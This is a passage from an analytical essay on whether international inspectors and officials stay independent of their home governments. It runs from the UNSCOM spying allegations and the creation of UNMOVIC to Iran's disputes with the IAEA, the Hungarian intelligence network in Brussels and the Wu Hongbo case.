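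His government has an even stronger legal position. Article 100(2) forbids it to try to influence officials in carrying out their responsibilities, and a debriefing held after the work is finished cannot influence that work. The questioning does put pressure on a person who has promised silence to the UN and depends on the government for a salary, and an inspector who expects a debriefing may take more careful notes on whatever interests his employer. But the article was written to stop governments from giving orders and is poorly suited to cases where they only ask questions.

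The inspector who carried a scanner on one of Ekeus's missions broke no rule, because Ekeus, as chairman, had approved both the mission and the disclosure. Any fault was Ekeus's, since he had to stay within the Security Council's mandate, and he had a respectable argument that he did.

Butler's position after March 1998 was more doubtful, because he let the United States decide who in UNSCOM could read the results. Crossette reported that a Russian and a Briton headed the unit that studied Iraqi concealment. If only Butler and Duelfer had access, the American condition kept the unit's own heads from seeing evidence about the subject they studied. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner 1999) describes a somewhat larger circle of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders, which still included no Russians. A chairman who lets a government choose which of his staff may see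 evidence comes close to taking an instruction from it. The United States could answer that it had only attached a condition to help that Butler was free to refuse.

American officials, Butler and Annan's spokesman all pointed out that the Council had called on every state to assist UNSCOM. That call fully answers the complaint that UNSCOM dealt with intelligence agencies, since it justifies states giving UNSCOM information. It does not justify their using UNSCOM's access to take information from Iraq.

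If Gellman's account is correct, the covert technicians are the clearest case of a breach. They took orders from an American agency while claiming to work for UNSCOM, sent information to their government and concealed this from the chairman. A staff member who did the same would violate Article 100(1), and a borrowed expert would violate the undertaking. The United States would also have broken its own promise in Article 100(2) to respect the exclusively international character of the work. That promise arguably covers only staff, but a state could then escape it by lending experts instead. Another argument, under the 1946 Convention on privileges and immunities, does not depend on employment status. The Convention protects UN property from interference by governments, and building secret antennas into UNSCOM's relay stations looks like interference.

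The UN never tested any of these claims. Iraq's representatives demanded action in January 1999, and its foreign minister was still asking the UN to investigate in September 2002.

### What ended UNSCOM

UNSCOM had no staff left in Iraq by the time the *Post* and the *Globe* published their reports in January 1999. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* records that Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. Iraq let the inspectors back in November but obstructed them, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the American and British air strikes of 16 to 19 December. These dates do not support as simple an explanation as Vest and Madsen gave in February 1999, when they wrote that the revelations had "ultimately killed" UNSCOM.

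The Security Council was already dividing in late 1997, when Russia and France began pressing for an end to active disarmament, to be followed by long-term monitoring and the lifting of sanctions. China took a similar view, while the United States and Britain insisted on full disarmament first. After the strikes Iraq said that UNSCOM could return only with a new leader and structure, and in early January it ruled out inspections of any kind. The United States and Britain could not force Iraq, even by bombing, to cooperate with UNSCOM when three permanent members no longer supported the commission in its existing form.

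The air strikes and the division in the Council were therefore probably enough to keep UNSCOM out. The spying reports made its return even less likely, because they gave its opponents an argument that its supporters could not easily answer. Diplomats told Crossette on 7 January that the reports were hurting the prospects of both the inspection system and Butler. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. A panel the Council had set up in January still wanted intrusive inspections, but with UN employees replacing borrowed experts wherever possible.

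The strikes and the spying may also have been connected. In a *Post* article of 17 January 1999, *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, the military analyst William Arkin examined the list of 100 targets and consulted almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew the planning. He counted 49 targets that belonged to the regime itself, such as palaces, secret police and guard units, and only 13 that were weapons facilities. He concluded that the files UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the files pilots used to bomb them.

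Butler strongly doubted this, arguing that the Pentagon had many sources and would not rely on one for something so serious. The overlap between inspected and bombed sites does not prove him wrong, since the United States had studied Iraq's security services by other means. Arkin's sources are better evidence than the overlap, but he did not name them. The overlap was probably enough for Iraq and its supporters on the Council, because the inspectors had asked to enter the presidential guard's buildings to look for weapons, and within weeks American missiles hit the guard's barracks.

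## The replacement inspectorate: UN contracts and one-way intelligence, 1999 to 2003

The Security Council started looking for a way to get inspectors back into Iraq while newspapers were still reporting on UNSCOM. On 30 January 1999 it invited Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to chair three panels on Iraq, one of them on disarmament. That panel's proposals shaped the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. UNMOVIC planned to hire most of its staff on UN contracts. It also adopted a one-way rule, under which governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return.

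### The Amorim panel

Amorim's disarmament panel had twenty members, drawn from UNSCOM, the IAEA, the UN Secretariat and elsewhere. One was Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman. The panel met in late February and again in late March, and Gellman's article on the hidden antennas appeared between the two sessions, on 2 March. If the article's unnamed sources were right that the CIA had told Duelfer about the antennas, he knew more than the rest of the panel about one of the failures it was trying to prevent.

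The panel had no mandate to investigate the spying allegations. The Council had asked how to restart inspections, and the members treated that as a technical question. The report that Amorim sent the Council in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999) did not discuss the allegations, although Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Disarmament Panel Makes Recommendations on Iraq* (1999) linked the panel's one-way rule to the newspaper stories. The panel was therefore proposing remedies for failures that no official body had established. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who became UNMOVIC's chairman, said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, an interview of June 2000, that he had not investigated UNSCOM's practices either and did not think he needed to.

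The panel wanted everyone the inspectorate appointed to count as an international civil servant under Article 100, which had not covered UNSCOM's borrowed experts. It also wanted the UN to limit its use of cost-free experts and to employ more people directly "wherever operationally possible", which left room to borrow staff in an emergency. All employees would sign an enforceable service agreement, whereas the only penalty under UNSCOM's undertaking had been to send the inspector home. The panel did not explain how anyone would enforce the new agreement, but added that it would need the full cooperation of member states. If an inspector leaked information to a state, the UN would most need the cooperation of that same state.

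The panel's recommendations on equipment were the part of its report most relevant to the antenna story. The panel called for specifications for all monitoring equipment in Iraq, down to the power units, and for the inspectorate to choose and buy new technology independently. With a written specification, a second engineer could at least have asked UNSCOM's borrowed technicians why a video relay needed an extra antenna. But the panel did not ask for a second engineer. It asked for "suitably qualified personnel" to maintain the equipment, a requirement that the American who reportedly designed the antennas would have met.

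The panel recommended that the inspectorate's relationship with governments that supplied intelligence should be "one-way only", and that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions. This limited the head of the inspectorate as well as its staff. Under a strict one-way rule, Ekeus could not have approved the scanner missions, because they depended on foreign agencies to decode the recordings.

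The panel allowed one exception, for dialogue with the suppliers to clarify what they had sent. It also hoped to make the inspectors less dependent on governments by giving them a stronger laboratory of their own and the ability to interpret satellite and aerial photographs themselves. These measures would not stop a government from hiding its own equipment in the inspectors' network, since it could do so without the chairman's permission.

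### The General Assembly's limits of 1997

The General Assembly had restricted the use of borrowed staff eighteen months before the panel reported, and for different reasons. In September 1997 it decided, in the resolution *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (UN General Assembly, 1997), that the UN should not seek such people to save money or use them to fill posts meant for regular staff. The Secretary-General could accept them only for very specialised jobs for which the UN had no expertise of its own, or for urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded mandate while the UN waited for the money to hire staff. The Assembly also asked him to phase out those already there who met neither condition (United Nations, 1997).

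Delegates in the Assembly's budget committee argued more about fairness between states than about espionage. According to a United Nations record of the debate, Japan's delegate worried about how governments' lending of staff would affect the organisation's international character and the geographical and gender balance of its staff. Governments that could afford to lend people were gaining a larger share of the work than their quota of posts would have given them. The Netherlands, speaking for the European Union and nine other countries, defended the practice. Its delegate pointed out that the Assembly had encouraged it in several resolutions, according to another United Nations record.

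These limits would have done little to change UNSCOM even if the Assembly had controlled its staffing. The first exception would have let in most of the inspectors, because they had skills that the UN lacks, such as expertise in biological warheads. The covert technicians might have been harder to justify, because a commercial company could presumably have installed video cameras. The Amorim panel cited UN policy when it recommended fewer cost-free experts, but its standard was stricter than that policy, since it wanted the inspectorate to hire specialists as well as clerks.

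### Resolution 1284 and the plan of April 2000

The Council took almost nine months to act on the panel's report. It adopted Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999), China's representative complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authorisation, and he wanted the Council to have absolute control over UNSCOM's successor. The British inquiry into the Iraq war later said, in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, that the Council decided to replace UNSCOM because of allegations that it had been biased and that Western intelligence agencies had used it to spy.

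Paragraph 6, as printed in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, required the new chairman to submit an organisational plan within 45 days of his appointment. He had to staff UNMOVIC with people "who would be regarded as international civil servants subject to Article 100", recruit them from the broadest possible geographical base and train them well in technical and cultural matters. The Council had now settled the legal question left open by the term "expert on mission". It made Iraq liable for all of UNMOVIC's costs but did not say whether the inspectors had to be on the UN payroll.

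Annan first nominated Ekeus as chairman, but the Council could not agree on him. In January 2000 it settled on Blix, who had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. Lynch (2000) reported in *Swede Hans Blix to Lead* that important members were still divided over how UNMOVIC should recruit its staff and handle foreign intelligence. Blix therefore had some freedom to decide both questions himself.

Under his plan, which the United Nations (2000) circulated in April, the UN would employ and pay most staff. UNMOVIC could take on cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. For extra inspectors, it would keep a roster of outside specialists, who had to complete UNMOVIC's training before joining and would receive a UN contract whenever they were called up. Even people who came for only a week or two, as many UNSCOM inspectors had, would therefore be trained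 first. Specialists on the roster still needed jobs between missions, though, and an expert on missiles or nerve agents was quite likely to work for a government.

Under the plan, UNMOVIC staff would learn the sites, targets and timing of inspections only if they needed to know, and the same rule would apply to the central database. Governments could give intelligence only to the chairman or to a new Office for Outside Information. The head of that office would assess it critically and share anything sensitive only with the chairman and people the chairman named. Blix had the impression that UNSCOM had taken in intelligence at many points and that several groups had handled it. With only one office handling it, UNMOVIC could know who had received a given report, which would help it trace a leak.

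Blix promised the suppliers of intelligence more control than the plan gave them. He told Arms Control Today that they would decide who besides himself and the head of the office could see their information, and whether inspectors could use it to choose a site or question Iraqis. He had followed the same practice at the IAEA. The promise resembled the American condition of 1998 that only Butler and Duelfer could see the intercepts. But UNSCOM had provided the cover for collecting those intercepts, whereas Blix's promise applied to intelligence that a government had gathered by itself and could have kept. Even so, a supplier could help to decide which sites the inspectors did not visit, by refusing to let them use its information.

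The one-way rule also had a gap, because UNMOVIC needed to tell governments what it wanted to know. The plan allowed staff to "indicate what may be of particular interest", and Blix did not think they could wait in silence for offers. If an inspector asks an agency about a particular factory, the agency learns that UNMOVIC suspects the factory and may soon visit it. This is much less information than a recording of Iraqi radio traffic, but other members of the Council do not have it.

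UNMOVIC also took over installing and maintaining its equipment. One of its own divisions would buy what the inspectors needed, working with the UN's procurement units and with governments, and maintain it in Iraq. Its engineers would normally work for the UN, so to repeat the antenna operation a government would have had to recruit one of them or tamper with the equipment before delivery, and either was possible. The plan provided for an internal audit by the UN Secretariat and for an official to look for weaknesses in UNMOVIC's work, but not for independent checks of what was inside the equipment.

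Two other decisions reduced the influence of particular states on UNMOVIC's leadership. Russia had wanted a group of political advisers inside UNMOVIC to deal with friction with Iraq. Blix left it out, and said that he would have senior advisers who understood the positions of Washington, Moscow and Beijing but would rely on his own judgement when they disagreed. The plan also left out the post of deputy chairman, which Gallucci and Duelfer had held. Duelfer resigned as Blix arrived. Aita (2000), in *Blix Takes Over UN Weapons Inspectors for Iraq*, reports that Blix called the resignation natural because an organisation should not have two heads, and planned to keep consulting Duelfer.

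### Expertise, speed and the supply of intelligence

Critics feared that UNMOVIC would lose what UNSCOM had learned. Inspectors often had to remember earlier Iraqi declarations to detect a false one, and the Arms Control Association reported concern that UNMOVIC would be less able to do this. Some Council members wanted none of the old inspectors, and negotiators removed a passage that would have explicitly allowed UNMOVIC to hire UNSCOM's staff from the final draft of Resolution 1284.

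The new rules caused only part of this loss. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, most of them after the work in Baghdad collapsed at the end of 1998. Those who remained on government contracts could apply for UN posts in competition with outsiders. Blix wanted to hire some of them so that they could pass on their knowledge to newcomers, and told Arms Control Today that he wanted both innovation and institutional memory. UNMOVIC also inherited UNSCOM's archive, but the documents were a poor substitute for inspectors who had been inside the factories.

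Hiring inspectors took longer than borrowing them. Blix wrote to every mission in New York asking for the names of biological, chemical and missile experts, then interviewed the candidates. He expected the first inspections to be possible at the end of August 2000, more than eight months after the Council created UNMOVIC. In 1991, inspectors were facing armed Iraqi guards less than three months after the Council passed Resolution 687. The delay did no harm, because UNMOVIC could not start inspections in Iraq until November 2002. By then it had been able to train people for more than two years, and Blix said in PBS's *U.N. Weapons Inspection* that some 220 were ready. An inspectorate that had to start work at once would not have that much time to hire and train staff.

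The letters to the missions also show how much UNMOVIC still relied on governments for recruitment. Blix received many names from Russia, China, France and Italy. He chose among them, but a government that wanted an informant in UNMOVIC could nominate one with excellent qualifications. UN pay and a UN contract would not reveal that the person had a second employer. Blix accepted that some UNSCOM staff might have had one. He said he would throw out anyone he found working for another agency, but the plan contained no procedure for finding such people.

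The objection to the one-way rule is that intelligence agencies are used to exchange. They give most to partners who can offer something in return, and UNSCOM could offer access to places that no agency could otherwise reach. Blix replied that UNMOVIC was "not in the intelligence-trading business". He thought agencies would send their best information only to an organisation that could protect their sources, as the Amorim panel had also predicted. This is plausible for material that a government wants inspectors to act on, but source protection gives an agency no reason to spend money on collecting something only the inspectors need.

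### Ekeus's objection and Blix's answer

Ekeus doubted that the new contracts changed anything important. In *Shifting Priorities*, an interview published by Arms Control Today in February 2000, he rejected Blix's description of UNMOVIC as more of a UN-style organisation. He said UNSCOM had been a UN operation too, and had borrowed staff because the Council wanted high quality at low cost without a permanent bureaucracy. Its staff had signed contracts with him that imposed "exactly the same obligations" as those of other UN field staff. Iraqi oil would pay for UNMOVIC, as it had for UNSCOM in its later years. He thought UNSCOM had failed only because the Council had lost its unity.

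Blix answered him in Yale-UN Oral History's *Hans Blix* (2000), recorded that May. He called the difference subtle, but thought it mattered whether all the inspectors were paid by the UN or by member states. He added that UNMOVIC had a firm organisational plan, which UNSCOM had never had, and a strict procedure for intelligence. He said the Council wanted a new body because UNSCOM had got a bad name with many Council members through its cooperation with Israel, the allegations that states had used it to collect unrelated secrets, and Scott Ritter's public campaigns.

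Ekeus was right about the money, and probably right that divisions in the Council did more than spying to end UNSCOM. His claim about obligations is weaker, because the undertaking the UN published in 1998 lacked Article 100's express ban on taking instructions.

Even if the promises had been identical, an inspector on a UN salary did not depend on his government for promotion, at least until his contract ended. UN pay therefore helps most with the ordinary, half-conscious loyalty of someone who does not want to annoy his employer. It helps much less against an intelligence officer who took the job to spy and will keep spying whoever pays him. The 1999 reports described both kinds of people, and Blix's remark about the payroll is a good answer only to concerns about the first.

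### UNMOVIC in Iraq, November 2002 to March 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was threatening to invade. They carried out more than 700 inspections at 500 sites, according to the American news programme Democracy Now!. The broadcaster RFE/RL noted that they had only three and a half months before they had to leave ahead of the war.

As he was leaving office in June 2003, Blix told Arms Control Today (*Interview with Hans Blix*) that little intelligence had come at first. He had asked Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, for more. The supply improved after the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which sent the inspectors back, and after Blix and the head of the IAEA met President Bush. From about January he had no complaint about the number of sites governments were suggesting.

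The increase in intelligence after Resolution 1441 is some evidence against the fear that governments would not share with a body that gave nothing back. The one-way rule was the same before and after the resolution, so it cannot explain the increase. The more likely reason is that the United States now wanted the inspectors to find something. That reason might not exist in another case, and Blix could not know what the agencies had withheld.

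The intelligence tips were poor. UNMOVIC visited many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested but found something at only three, and none of the finds concerned weapons of mass destruction. One was a collection of documents, which might have been part of an organised effort to hide papers or just work that a scientist had taken home. Many of the tips had come from satellite pictures, which are easy to misread, or from defectors.

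The one-way rule was not to blame for this. After the invasion, American teams with full access to their own government's intelligence searched for the same weapons, and Blix said they had not found the remaining sites very helpful either. The stockpiles did not exist, so the agencies could not have directed anyone to them. A freer exchange, in which inspectors could discuss their empty visits with the agencies in detail, might have led the agencies to doubt their sources sooner. The rule allowed some of this discussion, but the agencies would have had to listen.

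UNMOVIC remained partly dependent on the United States. Blix said the Americans had helped run its training courses and had offered it equipment, and they had been supplying satellite pictures since at least 2000. He mentioned this to show that Washington had supported him, and there is nothing sinister in it. But the Amorim panel had wanted independent procurement, and the Council had wanted a clearly international staff. An inspectorate that accepts instructors and equipment from a government still depends on that government's good faith.

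UNMOVIC had better relations with Iraq than UNSCOM had. Iraq never refused it entry to a site, although it had often refused UNSCOM. Blix had told his inspectors not to humiliate or provoke the Iraqis, and he thought their correct behaviour had helped. But the American troops gathering on the border probably had more to do with Iraq's cooperation than the inspectors' manners or contracts.

Iraqi officials called the inspectors spies "from time to time". According to Blix, they were complaining about questions they considered illegitimate, and he described nothing like the scanner missions or the antennas. He concluded from UNMOVIC's work that an international inspectorate could receive help from intelligence agencies and still be independent of them. But he was judging his own work, and a successful covert operation would have been hidden from him, as the antennas were reportedly hidden from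 Ekeus and Butler. UNMOVIC's inspectors were also in Iraq for less than four months, which is too short to prove much, since the antennas were reportedly in place for almost three years before a newspaper described them.

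## Home-state pressure on inspectors and officials since 2003

The IAEA has inspected Iran for decades with staff on its own payroll, so it provides a longer test than UNMOVIC of whether direct employment keeps staff loyal. The European Union and the UN Secretariat also employ most of their officials directly. UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, says that independence and impartiality have "largely stood the test of time". It is hard to tell whether that is true of leaks, because a successful leak leaves little trace.

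### Iran's refusals of inspectors

Under the standard safeguards agreement, in force in Iran since 1974, the IAEA needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. The state can object when the IAEA proposes the inspector or at any time afterwards, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the 35-state Board of Governors.

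This right gives the state some protection against spies. A government that suspects an inspector of working for an intelligence service can have the person replaced without proving it. Iraq had no such right under UNSCOM, and when it tried to exclude Americans in 1997, the Security Council condemned it.

Iran has also used the right against whole nationalities. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it, Iran barred 38 inspectors, who reportedly came from Western countries that had supported the sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, reportedly French and German, after the United States, Britain, France and Germany had criticised Iran at the Board. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, called the step disproportionate and unprecedented, and said Iran had removed about a third of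 the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Iran replied that it was acting within its rights.

Iran was correct about the law, but the timing suggests retaliation against governments more than suspicion of the inspectors. Iran had worked with some of the inspectors for years, and a critical statement by their governments did not make them more likely to be spies. By treating them as extensions of their home states, Iran rejected the premise of the independence rule, much as Khrushchev had in 1960.

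On other occasions Iran objected to what particular inspectors had done. In 2010 it barred two inspectors for what it called a false report about its nuclear work, and the Agency said it had full confidence in them. In 2019 it withdrew an inspector's accreditation after saying she had set off an explosives detector at the entrance to the Natanz enrichment plant. The Agency disputed Iran's account.

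The 2010 case shows how a state's right to refuse inspectors can influence even those who are entirely loyal to the Agency. An inspector who knows that an unwelcome finding may end an assignment has a reason to write more cautiously. This pressure comes from the inspected state, and a UN salary does not remove it. If a state turns away nationals of its critics, inspectors from friendlier countries will do more of the work, and some of their governments may want the inspections to find nothing.

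### Iran's complaints about leaks

Iran has complained for years that its confidential information does not stay inside the Agency. In October 2021 Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the release of such information had become routine and served "certain countries". According to *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021), a report by Iran's state news agency, IRNA, he cited Article VII.F of the Statute, which forbids staff to disclose secrets they learn through their work.

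Leaks of the Agency's restricted reports on Iran give the complaint some basis, but they are weak evidence that inspectors are disloyal. Journalists often obtain these reports within hours of the Agency sending them to member governments, and any of dozens of delegations could have passed one on. A diplomat who gives a report to a journalist may breach the Board's confidentiality, but he doesn't breach Article VII.F, which binds the Director General and the staff.

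Kamalvandi also objected to the amount of detail in the reports, which is a complaint about the Agency's official work of telling the Board what inspectors found. A state may reasonably argue that the Board doesn't need to know, for instance, exactly where equipment stands in a building. The Agency has to decide how much detail to include, and inspectors' loyalty oaths can't settle that question.

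Iranian officials have also made more serious claims with less support. In 2012 the head of the atomic energy organisation, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, told the IAEA's General Conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the Agency. He cited an explosion that had cut power lines to the underground plant at Fordow. Inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. The timing was suspicious, but such requests were regular, and Iran offered no public evidence that the inspectors had known about the explosion.

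The best-supported public claim of a leak from the Agency involves a state under inspection rather than an inspector's home state. In June 2025 Grossi said the Agency had established that Iran had obtained some of its confidential documents, which he considered incompatible with the spirit of cooperation. He did not say publicly how Iran got them, so the case does not prove that any staff member was working for Iran, but it does show that a state under inspection has its own reasons to seek informants among the inspectors.

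### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Around the time of the vote, an Iranian outlet began to publish documents that Tehran said it had taken from Israel, and Iranian media used them to accuse Grossi of cooperating with the Israeli government.

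Israel Hayom's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes two of the documents. One was an Israeli request for a meeting with Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The other was an email exchange between Israel's ambassador to the IAEA and someone called "Ali" about a university panel. The Iranian outlet identified Ali as an IAEA representative but did not substantiate this. The newspaper is Israeli and hardly neutral, but its account supports its judgement that the documents contained no concrete evidence. Grossi was an Argentine ambassador when he chaired the group, so he was not yet bound by the Agency's staff rules, and the meeting request does not show how he responded. Grossi suggested that the stolen material probably concerned Israel's Soreq research centre,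 which the IAEA inspects.

After the ceasefire, a deputy speaker of Iran's parliament announced that Iran would bar Grossi from its nuclear sites and remove the Agency's cameras. Dnevni avaz's *Iran zabranio direktoru IAEA pristup nuklearnim postrojenjima* reports that Iran believed Israel had obtained sensitive data about the sites through the cameras. Iran published no evidence of how a camera feed could have reached Israel. Given the antennas in UNSCOM's video relays, the fear is not absurd, but supporting it requires evidence about the particular equipment.

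In July Mahmoud Nabavian, a deputy chairman of the parliament's national security committee, said some inspectors were certainly spies. According to *تحركات مشبوهة وشرائح في الاحذية... بالادلة ايران تتهم الطاقة الذرية بالتجسس*, an Arabic news report of his interview, he claimed that Iran had found spying chips in their shoes and that the Agency gave Iran's secret reports to Israel. He spoke of evidence but did not produce the chips or name an inspector. He also asked how the Agency could have known about sites such as Natanz unless American satellites or another intelligence service had told it. An Iranian exile group had publicly revealed Natanz in 2002. Even if an intelligence service had supplied the tip, the one-way rule allows the Agency to receive information.

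In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, called Grossi an "obedient agent" of Iran's adversaries for giving them sensitive information. *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, published by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet sympathetic to Tehran, reports the accusation but cites no document or witness to support it. It also reports that Grossi told CNN during the 2025 war that the Agency had "no proof of a systematic effort" by Iran to build a nuclear weapon. Grossi would have had little reason to say that while Israel was justifying its attack if he had been serving Israel.

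Iran has a better argument about how others use the Agency's work. In September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Two days later the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman accused Grossi of making technical reporting a link in a chain that led to war, as Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) records. Governments planning an attack can use a report that lists what each building contains, and can cite it to justify the attack, even if no inspector is disloyal.

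Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, raised a similar concern on 15 November. He said the request to inspect the bombed sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He offered no evidence for this. Still, the United States sits on the Board and would learn whether its bombs had worked from any honest inspector's report that an underground hall had collapsed or survived. The staff rule cannot prevent this. The Agency could delay or omit such details, but it would then be withholding information that the Board needs to judge whether any nuclear material is missing.

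By that date inspectors had been away from Iran's main enrichment sites for more than sixteen months. They had visited the Bushehr power station but did not know what had become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. In a report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the Agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return. Five days later Grossi said the Agency could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

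When the Board met on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that they were reversing cause and effect by blaming the victim of an attack for the disruption, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Gharibabadi had already said that access would have to wait until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Eslami added that the Agency could not demand to inspect sites under attack unless it also condemned the attacks (UA.News, *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites*).

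These conditions concern the war and the Agency's political stance, so changing the inspectors would not satisfy them. No public evidence shows that an IAEA inspector spied on Iran for a home state. One may still have done so, since the antennas in Iraq reportedly went unnoticed for years. But Iran controlled the sites, watched the inspectors closely and had strong reason to publish any good evidence of spying.

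### Hungarian intelligence officers in Brussels

The best-documented recent attempt by a government to use its nationals on an international staff took place in the European Union. Most EU officials are permanent employees, and their staff regulations forbid them to take instructions from governments or disclose unpublished information. In October 2025 the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36, *Der Spiegel* in Germany and *De Tijd* in Belgium reported that between 2012 and 2018 Hungarian intelligence officers posed as diplomats at Hungary's permanent representation in Brussels, its embassy to the EU, and tried to recruit Hungarians who worked for the EU. One of the officers had a post in the section for cohesion policy, which concerns EU money for poorer regions.

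The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an inquiry. On 8 May 2026 its spokesman said it had found no serious security breach. He also said nobody had shown that the officers had recruited any Commission staff, according to ParlamentníListy.cz's *Magyar vyhrál nad Orbánem. Ejhle, v Bruselu skončilo vyšetřování*, which relayed a Euronews report.

The Commission's own document was less reassuring than this. Politico obtained it in July, and Antena 3's *Rețeaua de spionaj a lui Viktor Orban a supravegheat ani la rând* relays its contents. The inquiry had confirmed that the network existed. It found that Hungary's services sent several officers to the representation between 2013 and 2016, and that they approached Hungarian officials of the Commission and tried to get detailed information about its work on subjects of particular interest to the Hungarian government. It remained unproven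 whether any official gave them that information.

The officers chose their targets by nationality, as the independence rule assumes a home state will. They asked for information, and the published findings do not describe attempts to change the officials' decisions.

The officers were discreet at first but became much more conspicuous from 2015. Hungarian officials in Brussels warned one another, or at least gossiped, and this apparently made the network less effective. The Commission announced its inquiry only after the press reports of October 2025, about ten years later. Either officials reported the approaches at the time and the Commission took no public action, or the people most likely to notice a home state's recruiters told only their compatriots.

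The Commission wrote that, with its limited tools, it could not assign responsibility to anyone beyond the intelligence officers. It could question its own staff but had no power to search the files of a member state's secret service. The UN had cited the same limitation in 1999. It is also uncertain when the activity ended. As far as the Commission knew, it had stopped in 2016, but the officer whom journalists placed in the cohesion section reportedly stayed until 2017.

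Much of the publicity concerned Olivér Várhelyi, who led the representation from 2015 and later became Hungary's member of the Commission. He has denied knowing of the activities and told members of the European Parliament that no intelligence service had ever approached him. The inquiry made no finding against him. Péter Magyar, who defeated Viktor Orbán in Hungary's election of April 2026, has accused him of not telling "the whole truth". Magyar was a diplomat at the representation until 2015, so he may know something about the activities, but he was also a political opponent of the government that nominated Várhelyi.

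The day before Magyar was due to take office, the Commission announced that it had closed the inquiry. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, said he would have waited another three days because the new government might have had more information (444, *Az Európai Bizottság belső vizsgálata tisztázta Várhelyi Olivért a brüsszeli kémügyben*, 2026). His criticism seems fair, because an organisation that cannot investigate a secret service depends on that service's own government for help, and a change of government is one of the few occasions when such help is likely.

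### Wu Hongbo and the UN forum

The main evidence in the case of Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who ran the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs from 2012 to 2017, came from Wu himself. In April 2017 Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, was attending the UN's yearly forum on indigenous issues in New York when UN security officers stopped him in a hallway and made him leave, although he had full accreditation. Human Rights Watch's *China's Rights Abuses Infect UN* (2017) reported the incident a month later.

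After leaving the UN, Wu talked about the expulsion on Chinese state television. Tavadian quotes him as saying that, on questions of China's sovereignty and security, "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests". Most accounts date the broadcast to December 2018, but UNPO's *Politics & Diplomacy* (2019) gives 25 April 2019. Isa was then vice-president of UNPO, an organisation for unrepresented peoples.

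Wu told his television audience that excluding Isa was a defence of China's interests, which is hard to reconcile with UN officials' promise to regulate their conduct "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". An official in his position might have had another, legitimate reason to exclude him. China had obtained an Interpol notice for Isa's arrest, which Interpol withdrew only in 2018, and the UN may turn away people it considers a security risk. Wu may have been exaggerating his patriotism for viewers at home, but he evidently expected them to admire a UN official for putting his country first.

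Wu may have known what Beijing wanted and acted without being told to, though that would still have breached Article 100's broader rule on conduct. No tribunal or UN inquiry ruled on the matter, and the UN could no longer dismiss him. In 2019 the Chinese government appointed him its special representative for European affairs.

The way the department's head was chosen probably contributed to the problem. From 2007, four Chinese diplomats in succession held the post, although the General Assembly had endorsed the principle that no post should belong to any one state. A government that expects to fill a post again has a reason to treat its holder as its own representative, and the holder knows that this government arranged the appointment.

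### Disloyalty without a home state

Other cases suggest that nationality is an incomplete guide to whom an official might serve. In 2013 a German court sentenced Manfred Koenig, a German computer specialist who worked for NATO at the Ramstein air base, to seven years in prison for espionage. Tavadian writes that he sold secret data to Russian intelligence, and cites a newspaper report that the Russians had paid him five million dollars. His home state was the victim of the crime, so checks on his ties to the German government would have missed him.

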